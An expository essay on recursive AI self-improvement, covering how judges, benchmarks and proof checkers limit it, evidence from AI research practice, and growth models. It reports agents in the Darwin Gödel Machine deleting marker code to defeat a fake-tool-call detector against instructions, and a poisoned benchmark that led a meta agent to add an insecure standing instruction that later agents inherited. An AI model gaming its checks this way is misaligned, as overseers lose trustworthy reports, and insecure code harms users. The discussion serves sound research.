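2. Running the candidate, for example against a test suite. This is reliable as far as it goes, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. Learned judges, meaning models that score the work. Their own competence limits them, and a candidate can learn to exploit them.
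4. The system's own confidence, or how often it agrees with itself.

They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest at the top of this order and weakest at the bottom. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, work at the top two levels. At the bottom, models that rely on criticising their own reasoning often fail to improve it. The lower levels cover more tasks, since a model can offer an opinion on anything but a proof checker handles only formal proofs.

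Chen and colleagues warn that this is a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". They have no common scale for comparing a gain in theorem proving with a gain in essay writing. One person classified the papers, with the help of keyword rules. The survey also includes exceptions in both directions. In one study of models learning to write code, the tests were sound but the training process failed. The success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. In another study, a model got better at writing code by training on samples of its own output, with no checker.

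The pattern may also reflect how many researchers work in each field. Chen and colleagues suggest that fields where work is easy to check attract more researchers, because experiments are fast and results are easy to publish. If ten times as many people work on code as on law, the best results will be in code even if both fields are equally open to self-improvement.

### Counting where loops exist

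Tan and colleagues go further and state as a law that "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier" of self-improvement. They counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 domains and placed each domain on a rung from 1 to 5 by how people check its practical work. Work on rung 1 is checked by tests and exact answers, on rung 2 by simulation, on rung 3 by reproducing a published result, on rung 4 by experiments with an instrument, and on rung 5 by expert opinion where there is no agreed answer.

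Fifty-three of the 55 loops were in domains on the first three rungs. The rank correlation between a domain's rung and its number of loops was −0.75. Economics, clinical medicine, law, history and philosophy, all on rung 5, had only one loop among them, although models did well on exams in these subjects. That loop sorted legal cases by criminal charge, which is an easily checked part of law.

For the 17 domains with exam scores, Tan and colleagues then tested whether each factor still correlated with loops after controlling for the other. The correlation with rung remained strong, at −0.67. The correlation with models' capability fell from 0.64 to 0.45, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They concluded that checkability decides where loops appear.

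With so few domains, this doesn't show that capability is unimportant. The 95% confidence intervals for the remaining correlations mostly overlap, running from about −0.06 to 0.77 for capability and from about 0.26 to 0.87 for the rung (ignoring its sign). Capability is also poorly measured, since Tan and colleagues found that models score 35 to 83 points lower on a field's practical work than on its exams. That much measurement error tends to make a factor look weaker than it is.

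A more basic limitation is that the count records how many loops researchers have built, not how much any loop improved or how many attempts failed. The census included only systems with a reported quantitative result on a named benchmark, which favours fields with convenient benchmarks. Tan and colleagues explain the law by saying that people build loops where closing them takes little effort. This is a reasonable account of researchers' choices, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone put as much effort into a loop for clinical medicine, with doctors as judges. The census is evidence that easy-to-use judges are scarce outside a few fields, but only indirect evidence that better judges are impossible there.

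### How a fixed test runs out

When two agents both get full marks on a fixed test, the judge has no reason to prefer either, so selection can't advance the self-improvement loop any further. The moderate version of the recognition objection predicts this ceiling. The ceiling can be high, since selecting agents on Python tasks also improved their performance in other languages. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, although tests that measure speed do not.

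The test becomes less useful well before every agent gets a perfect score. An agent that scores 93% on 60 tasks leaves only about four unsolved. Distinguishing an agent with a true success rate of 93% from one with 96% takes about 900 tasks per agent, by the standard of evidence used in the chess example. If several agents can solve every task of that difficulty, adding more tasks of the same kind won't help distinguish them.

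New benchmarks now become too easy for AI models quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%, too low to separate them. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software around it and 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models. A self-improvement loop that had adopted the test in spring would have needed a new test by winter. Designers can write harder tests, but once models can solve everything that people can, designers will need problems whose answers they can check but not find themselves.

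Saturation is easy to see. A worse failure occurs when the measured score keeps rising after the true score has begun to fall, as in the theorem about six tasks and three updates. Chen and colleagues describe the standard result on learned judges. Gao and colleagues trained systems to score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer. As training raised the predicted rating, true quality rose and then declined.

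A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the true quality of most candidates follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge measures it perfectly. On average, one candidate in a thousand is an exception, which uses a trick to earn the highest possible score although its true quality is only 0. If the judge picks the best of 10 candidates, the winner's expected true quality is about 1.5. With 100 candidates it is 2.3. With 1,000 it drops to 1.2, because there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate uses the trick and wins. In all three cases, the judge is right about 99.9% of candidates on average.

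The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a real example of cheating on a test. Zhang and colleagues set it to stop a coding agent from inventing the results of tools it had never used. The agent's program attached special markers to genuine tool calls, and the scoring treated any marker in the model's own text as a sign of a faked call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by removing faked calls from its output. Another scored a perfect 2 by deleting the code that wrote the markers, so the detector found nothing even though the original problem remained. The instructions had forbidden changes to the markers, and the agents could not see the checking code. Cheating was more common when they could see it.

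The damage can also outlast the faulty test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who slipped tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates into a hyperagent's benchmark. The meta agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip checking that a website is genuine. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction apparently survived because those rounds did not select against it.

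Some systems avoid running out of tasks by writing their own. In self-play training, one model sets problems and another tries to solve them, and the setter earns a reward for problems at the edge of the solver's ability. Chen and colleagues report that setters tend to settle on a narrow range of problems that reliably earn the reward. The solver then keeps improving on these problems but learns little else. This doesn't lower its score, because the test no longer includes the tasks it has stopped practising.

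A self-improvement loop may also have a sound and varied test of something that is no longer worth improving. Chen and colleagues call this frame lock-in and think it is the hardest failure to detect, since every measurement inside the loop can look good. They cite a study in which agents could read records of earlier failed attempts at open-ended research tasks. The records sped up progress, but they could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier approach. Chen and colleagues propose a benchmark of outdated goals that would score a system on whether it notices they are outdated, but nobody has built one. Noticing that a goal is outdated is part of choosing a research direction, and no test suite exists for that either.

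### Judges that change with the agents

Many researchers now try to improve the evaluator as well as the system, because a fixed test is useful only up to a point. Iacob and colleagues found that a long search stalled under a fixed evaluation, so they developed the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. Chen and colleagues count at least five cases in 2026 where separate groups arrived at similar ideas. In one of them, a model writes both programs and the tests for them. Tests written this way tend to share the errors of the programs they came with, so the method keeps a population of each and uses each to debug the other.

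An evolving judge can keep separating candidates after a fixed one would have stopped, but its scores don't mean the same thing in every round. Suppose an agent gets half its answers right throughout. At first the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so it passes 55% of the agent's work. Some rounds later it has become more lenient and accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so it passes 77.5%, although the agent has not improved. Tan and colleagues make the general point that a score can rise because the system has improved or because the standard has changed, and that nothing inside the loop shows which has happened. More measurements by the same judge would not distinguish between these two explanations.

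Testing the judge on a hundred answers that people had already marked would reveal the change, because it now accepts wrong answers three times as often. This works only if neither the agents nor the judge can alter the marked answers. Tan and colleagues therefore keep the final test, its tasks, the rule for releasing a new version and the records of past runs where their system cannot edit them. Similarly, the hyperagents could not change how their system scored them or, in the main experiments, how it selected parents.

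The hyperagent experiments also show that a loop can improve a judge when it has such a reference. Predicting a conference's decisions and grading mathematics both involve judging, and people had already supplied the verdicts for each. On held-out papers, the best evolved reviewers agreed with the conferences' decisions 71% of the time, compared with 63% for a reviewer that researchers had built by hand. One agent's stored notes show that, after a change to its instructions, it was accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. Detecting this drop required the conferences' real decisions. The agent then wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

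A fixed reference is also a fixed test, so it has a ceiling too. Marked answers can show that a judge is reliable on questions people have settled, but not on questions beyond them. The reference's task is easier than the judge's, though, because it only has to reveal when the judge is going wrong. Its owners can also add to it as experiments finish, forecasts come true or people settle new questions.

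Chen and colleagues describe a system, A-Evolve-Training, that detected such a problem by itself. It spent several weeks refining a language model with 30 billion parameters without human involvement, choosing the training data, launching the runs and deciding which versions to keep. Partway through, new versions kept setting records on the system's own development score while their results on an outside measure stayed flat. The system began to treat a high development score as evidence against a version. It finished eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. The outside measure revealed the problem, and nobody yet knows how rarely a system could be checked against one and still keep improving.

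## Evidence from AI research in practice

The judges in these self-improvement loops mostly score candidates on tasks that people can already do. In November 2026, a simple program verified a mathematical result that nobody had managed to produce in 167 years. Such work is easy to check once it exists, but AI research is harder to check because much of it is deciding which question to ask and when to give up on an answer.

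### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to every complex number s except 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is 1/2. If he was right, the count of prime numbers up to any number stays close to a simple formula.

The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, his company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

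A Lean proof is code that a small program called the kernel checks to confirm that it proves the statement. Leonardo de Moura (2025), who started the Lean project, introduces Lean with a definition of odd numbers, a theorem, a correct proof and an incorrect one. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so if the theorem is that the square of an odd number is odd, the proof has to supply a whole number m for which n² = 2m + 1. The kernel accepts a proof that supplies m = 2k² + 2k, because each step of the algebra follows by a permitted rule, and rejects one that supplies m = 2k² + k, because the two sides don't match.

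The kernel checks each step of a proof in the same way, regardless of why anyone chose it or where the argument is going. The work of checking therefore depends on how long and detailed the proof is, and hardly at all on how much insight it took to find.

Mathematicians used to check proofs by rereading them, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how a tiny error could invalidate a proof that seemed complete. Rereading would not have worked for the first version of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof, because someone who read a line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to get through its 17 million lines. A second version, posted on 25 November, has only 76,000 lines, which the same reader could finish in about two weeks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions by computer in *Alpöge/Claude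 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The kernel has no ability in number theory, yet it can reliably tell a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an incorrect one. The absolute version of the recognition objection is therefore false in this domain, where r(x) is far above x.

But the kernel checked only the proof, not the intelligence of whoever produced it. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The certificate doesn't show how much each contributed. It also can't rank two systems that both prove the theorem, though mathematics has many other unsolved problems that might.

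### What the kernel leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that the code proves the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches Riemann's conjecture. For instance, functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns the zeta function a value at s = 1, where it is undefined. A careful statement excludes that point because the assigned value is irrelevant to the conjecture. A careless author could also add the conclusion as an axiom, and the checker would accept the resulting proof, although Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

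*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that defined the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and included a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone checking a claimed proof can therefore compare it with a statement written before the proof existed. Reading that statement and the definitions behind it takes far less work than reading the proof, and many people can do it independently.

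People had also decided that the problem was worth solving. Riemann chose the question, and generations of mathematicians confirmed his choice by deriving other results from it. The kernel would also certify the product of two enormous numbers, which nobody wants to know, so it would not help a system that had to pick its own questions decide which ones were worth answering.

### Agents with an unpublished research question

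*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do AI research that can't be graded automatically. In what they call a shadow evaluation, the researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked that paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

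The alternative was to submit the agents' papers to a conference anonymously, but conference reviewing is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

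The experiment used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting drift in the data given to models for tables. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing resources for experiments and full web access. The authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

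The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments almost unaided, so engineering wasn't the problem. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents also began with good ideas. Both sets of authors thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped each one too soon when the results were weak. Because they had started with the most ambitious idea, they ended with the least interesting. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

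AI reviewers had judged the drafts fairly well, although this looks like a failure of judgement. Each agent could send its paper to a reviewing subagent, which raised many of the faults that the authors later found and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started again. The reviews also mixed fatal faults with trivial ones, so an agent that could not rank them had little idea what to fix first. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, and both agents gave its praise too much weight. Levy makes the same complaint about novices, who may choose badly among the people who assess work they can't do themselves.

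Kirgis and colleagues suggest that there may be a generation-verification gap in research, which a developer could use for training. They add that two bad papers can't establish that the gap exists. A reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. Testing whether these reviewers can recognise good work would require giving them good papers to review.

The sample is very small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Some of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw much the same failures, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited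 the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Stronger models have appeared since August, so the scores describe the agents of mid-2026.

### Judging a proposal before the experiment

A researcher with a hundred ideas and the resources for three experiments has to judge most of the ideas on paper, like the person in 1517 with a thousand blueprints. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) measured how well language models make such judgements in machine learning.

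They started from 35,209 submissions to ICLR, another large conference, and kept 1,099 on which reviewers had broadly agreed. The reviewers had rated the soundness of the methods high in 641 of these and low in 458. A model extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. Twelve models then judged from the plan alone whether the experiment could properly test the hypothesis.

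With an ordinary prompt, the models on average approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones, which Ho and colleagues call an optimism bias. When they told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, the approval rate fell to 19.9% for unsound proposals, but also to 36.2% for sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been one of the better models at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, rejected every proposal under the stricter prompt.

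Even so, the average model selected better than no judge at all. The published rates give the share of sound proposals among those approved:

| Judge | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approvals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% | 63% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 72% |
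| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 74.6% | 35.4% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 66.4% | 27.8% | 77% |

So the models have some ability to select, and the best have a fair amount. Whether this is enough depends on what share of the proposals are sound. If only one in ten were, as might happen when an agent writes thousands of them, only about 21% of the last judge's approvals would be sound.

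The labels are imperfect because the original reviewers had read whole papers, and good results may have made a method look better than its plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals those researchers judged unsound. The benchmark is easier than real research in one respect, because it leaves out the middling cases.

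Research judgement also involves more than soundness, because a flawless experiment may answer a question that is not worth asking. *rTaste* (2026) examines early research judgement more broadly, including whether an idea is new. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol searched the literature and labelled 415 proposed experiments for novelty. Claude labelled 28 as close variants of existing work, while GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 115 as close variants and two as equivalent to existing work. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

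That figure makes the judges look more at odds than they were. Given those totals, an agreement of 0.27 means that GPT-6.1 Sol also objected to about 25 of the 28 experiments Claude objected to. The two models largely agreed about which experiments were least original but disagreed about how strict to be. The prompts in *SoundnessBench* also changed strictness. A developer can adjust strictness given a few reliable verdicts, but a judge that ranks the candidates in the wrong order is harder to fix.

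### Anthropic's own record

In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on its progress towards recursive self-improvement. The essay defines this as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that the company has not yet reached that point. Fortune (2026) attributes the essay to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark and reports its main figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, and engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude's share had been under 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

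The essay is less confident about AI's ability to choose what to build. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the essay lists research taste among the things that remain hardest for AI. Clark told Axios in May (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026) that people outside the technology had always needed to come up with the ideas. In the same interview, he predicted that a system that could make a better version of itself when asked would more likely than not exist by the end of 2028.

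Eight times as much code does not necessarily mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, points out that faster coding can raise the output of code only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If engineers spent half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would only double their output. An eightfold rise implies that the other work took at most an eighth of their time, that it sped up too, or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old code. The last seems likely to be part of the explanation, since people run more speculative tests when tests take less work.

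Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, the share of research and development that AI carries out. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of this work at Anthropic by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy.

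Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI was in charge. A judge that shares the worker's blind spots may overrate the work, although deciding who led a task is easier than deciding whether it was worth doing. The share of tasks led by AI is also a poor measure of who makes rare decisions. If one task in a thousand is choosing what the next model should be, AI could lead 99% of the tasks while people still set the direction.

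### METR's assessment

METR staff then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

METR used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR said it would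 not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

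Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic withheld the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would bear directly on whether human judgement is holding the work back.

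Even people with full access found the acceleration hard to judge. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

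The assessment is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI development, but poor evidence about selection without people. People at Anthropic still chose the directions, and the index mainly counts work that a test can score.

### What the word "self" covers

Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on technology, has criticised what "self" means in claims of AI self-improvement. At Anthropic, the word obscures that what improves each year is a company: its staff, models, chips and the data it buys. Claude writes most of the code, but it doesn't decide which version of Claude replaces it, and the replacement is a newly trained network rather than a modified version of the old one.

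Someone worried about an intelligence explosion can reply that if each model helps the company produce the next one faster, progress compounds whether or not the process counts as self-improvement. That is a fair answer about speed, but it works less well against the recognition objection, which Mahoney framed around a parent with sole authority to choose among its children. When the choice also depends on people, benchmark results and paying customers, rapid progress neither confirms nor refutes his claim. Because laboratories currently build AI this way, his case is less relevant to their work.

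### The cost of finding out

AI researchers can partly measure whether one design is better than another. If a researcher thinks a new architecture will learn faster, the laboratory can train a model with it and measure the result. Researchers call such an improvement a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a training run does as well as one that used 1.5 times as much computation before the improvement. Two independent multipliers of 1.5 together give 2.25. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a forecast that Claude will eventually find these multipliers entirely by itself.

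Agents already do well on small versions of this task. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which a program measures the outcome, including speeding up the training of a small language model and improving a strong model with a weaker one's supervision. The developers report that agents beat the human baseline in both. These are open research problems in a sense, since nobody knows the best answer, but the agent doesn't have to decide what counts as better.

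AI researchers can only partly measure how good an idea is, because full-sized trials are expensive and slow. A laboratory might test ideas at 1% of the size of its main training run, and so try a hundred of them for the price of one full run. But some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, and researchers can't tell which from the small trial. The price of a decisive trial may also rise with each generation of models, and the technologist Ramez Naam argues that each further step in intelligence takes disproportionately more work.

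*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much these trials slow progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute still does, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from software. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase ninefold, the square of the threefold software speed-up.

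Allowing for uncertainty in both steps, Cotra gets a factor of four to nine, then raises it to perhaps ten because the easier ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve. These estimates are rough, but they explain how a very large gain in labour can only double progress. Researchers find out which ideas work by running experiments, so a shortage of compute for experiments is largely a shortage of capacity to judge ideas. This is the weakest version of the recognition objection.

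The same figures limit how much time researchers can have spent choosing directions. By Kwa's reasoning, if AI didn't help with those choices, a tenfold gain is possible only if choosing used to take less than a tenth of researchers' time. That is quite plausible, since someone may choose a project in a week and spend months on it. But choosing takes up a larger share of their time as the rest of the work speeds up. If choosing used to take 5% of the time and the other 95% now goes twenty times as fast, researchers get about ten times as much done and spend about half their time choosing. Making the rest of the work infinitely fast would then only about double their output.

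### Whether research taste can be trained

Research taste is the ability to guess which questions and approaches will prove worth pursuing. The best reason to think it will remain a limit is that good feedback on it is scarce, since a laboratory runs few large projects and rarely learns how the alternatives would have turned out. Training on experts' opinions would supply more feedback, but the NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions even when judging finished papers. A model trained to win such experts' approval would learn their fashions as well as their insight. It would also get no useful feedback on ideas that experts can't yet appreciate, which are the ones an intelligence explosion would need.

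Scoring well on research tasks with a fixed measure doesn't obviously help, either. The agents in the shadow evaluations could run any experiment they liked, but they didn't recognise that a failed test on artificial data is a weak reason to abandon a good idea, and they didn't learn this from negative reviews of the paper.

On the other hand, claims that a skill was beyond AI have often been true only of the previous year's models. Nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to fail at engineering work that the agents then completed. Taste may also be trainable. A human researcher acquires it from perhaps a hundred projects in a career, and many of the lessons are ambiguous. A laboratory could have agents run thousands of small projects to completion, each with a forecast made beforehand, and train a model on the difference between forecast and result. By the standard of the chess example,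 about 780 paired trials are enough to confirm that one judge's picks beat another's 55% of the time. No person could run that many, but a cluster could run them in weeks if the experiments were small.

Mathematics gives this side some support. Finding a proof that runs to millions of lines requires a great many decisions about which intermediate result to try next, and most of them can't be judged until much later. A prover with mechanical skill but no sense of which results to pursue would have got lost. A reliable check at the end was apparently enough to make that sense worth developing, at least with Alpöge's guidance along the way.

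The second case seems stronger for choices whose results arrive quickly and hold at larger scale, which probably include many of the daily decisions in AI research. It is much weaker for choices that can be tested only with a full-sized model or over several years. For those, taste would have to carry over from small projects to large ones, and nobody has shown how far it does. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with stronger models and more papers. If the papers' authors began to accept the agents' work, that would be better evidence about research judgement than any further rise in Claude's share of the code.

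## Models of growth and the positions in the singularity debate

A laboratory that has trouble telling its good ideas from its bad ones still makes progress, but more slowly. Whether a self-improving system could keep improving this way for hundreds of rounds depends on how quickly it gets worse at judging candidates as the candidates get better.

### Selection with a noisy judge

Suppose a system produces 100 candidate successors in each round. Their true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the current version's true score. The judge sees only measured scores, which also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ with the true scores. The judge keeps the candidate with the highest measured score, which becomes the starting point for the next round. On average, the winner's true score is about 2.5ρ higher than its predecessor's, as in the earlier calculation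 with a hundred candidates.

A judge with ρ = 0.4 is poor, because its scores account for only 16% of the variation in true scores. The system still gains 1.0 per round, and if ρ never changes, the gains continue without end. If ρ halves every round, the gains are 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never passes 2.0. Slower declines give results in between:

| Correlation in round n | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
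|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 throughout | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.4/√n | 5.0 | 18.6 | 61.8 |
| 0.4/n | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.4, halving every round | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the correlation is 0.4/n, the judge is practically guessing by round 100. The total gain takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10, but it still grows without limit. So weak judging slows improvement, and improvement stops only if the judging worsens fast enough.

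The model is an illustration, and its assumptions favour continued progress. The spread of the candidates never shrinks, so the proposer never runs out of ideas. The bell curves also leave out the rare candidate that tricks the test. In the table, ρ depends on the number of rounds, whereas in the recognition objection it depends on the candidates' level. On the absolute version, ρ falls to zero once the candidates reach the judge's level. On the moderate version, this happens at some higher ceiling, and on the weakest version ρ may keep falling but never reaches zero.

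A developer can compensate for a worse judge, but some ways of doing so take much less work than others. If ρ has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, restoring the old gain by producing more candidates would take about two million of them instead of 100. If the judge's errors are random, the developer can instead restore it by testing each of the 100 candidates five times and averaging the results. Averaging does not remove errors that the judge shares with the candidates.

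### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Because the spread in this model is constant, a small gain in one round does not reduce the gain in the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered the case where each improvement has to produce the next, and took the key question to be how much further improvement a system gets when it reinvests an improvement in its own design.

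He explained the idea with a nuclear pile, while warning that he did not mean it as an argument by analogy. In a pile, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Yudkowsky described three positions on self-improvement in these terms:

- With k below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". For most interesting tasks, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computation, so w units of work might produce a return of only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, where it practically stays.
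- With k slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy is full of clever agents who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would speed this up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double every month to every year.
- With k well above 1, there is an "intelligence explosion". Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People also never had the chance to use the profits of agriculture or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could do the equivalent.

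Yudkowsky defends the third position and calls this short version of the evolutionary argument greatly oversimplified. The argument also relies on natural selection, an external process that did not become less reliable at selecting better brains as brains improved. The fossil record therefore provides little evidence about the returns for a mind that has to rely on its own assessment.

A judge with correlation ρ captures a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect judge would capture. If the same is true when gains are reinvested, weak judging reduces k to ρk. Suppose a perfect judge would give k = 2. With ρ = 0.4, ρk is only 0.8, and one unit of improvement leads to four more before the process dies out. A weak judge can therefore stop this kind of growth even if it gets no worse, although it only slowed growth when the spread was constant. Anyone who defends an explosion on these grounds has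 to show that k is large enough to keep ρk above 1.

Yudkowsky points out that the bricks in a uranium pile don't push a neutron-absorbing rod back out, whereas a rational agent will try to get round an obstacle. This difference helps the defender, because an AI system held back by its judge would have a good reason to work on better tests. But it helps only if the system can find out that the judge is the problem, and if better tests exist.

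The first pile also shows how a slow step can set the pace. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago reached k = 1.0006. About 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products, and without them k would have been 0.9946. The reaction needed these late neutrons to grow, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons alone had given k = 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Self-improvement might depend on slow tests in the same way. If quick tests alone left k just below 1 and month-long trials raised it just above, the system would improve at the pace of the trials.

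### The time each generation takes

Time is central to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Toby Ord of Oxford University published in August 2026. He starts from a common model borrowed from growth economics, in which the speed of progress depends on the capability A that AI has already reached:

dA/dt = cAˢ.

Growth is slower than exponential if s is below 1, and exponential if s is 1. If s is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects a real quantity to do this, but the model could still fit well over a large range before it breaks down.

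Ord has two main criticisms of the formula. It makes all faster-than-exponential growth end in a singularity, but some such growth does not. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date. The formula also treats progress as continuous, although developers have to build each AI system before it can help build the next.

Growth in steps differs greatly from continuous growth. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite at t = 1. If instead A increases by A² once per round, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A grows extremely fast but is still finite after any finite number of rounds, so it can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then.

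Ord proves that a singularity requires the round times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. Suppose A rises by 1 each round, and the rounds take half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Then A passes every limit within a year. But if the nth round takes 1/n years, there is no singularity however large the gains are, because the round times add up to infinity.

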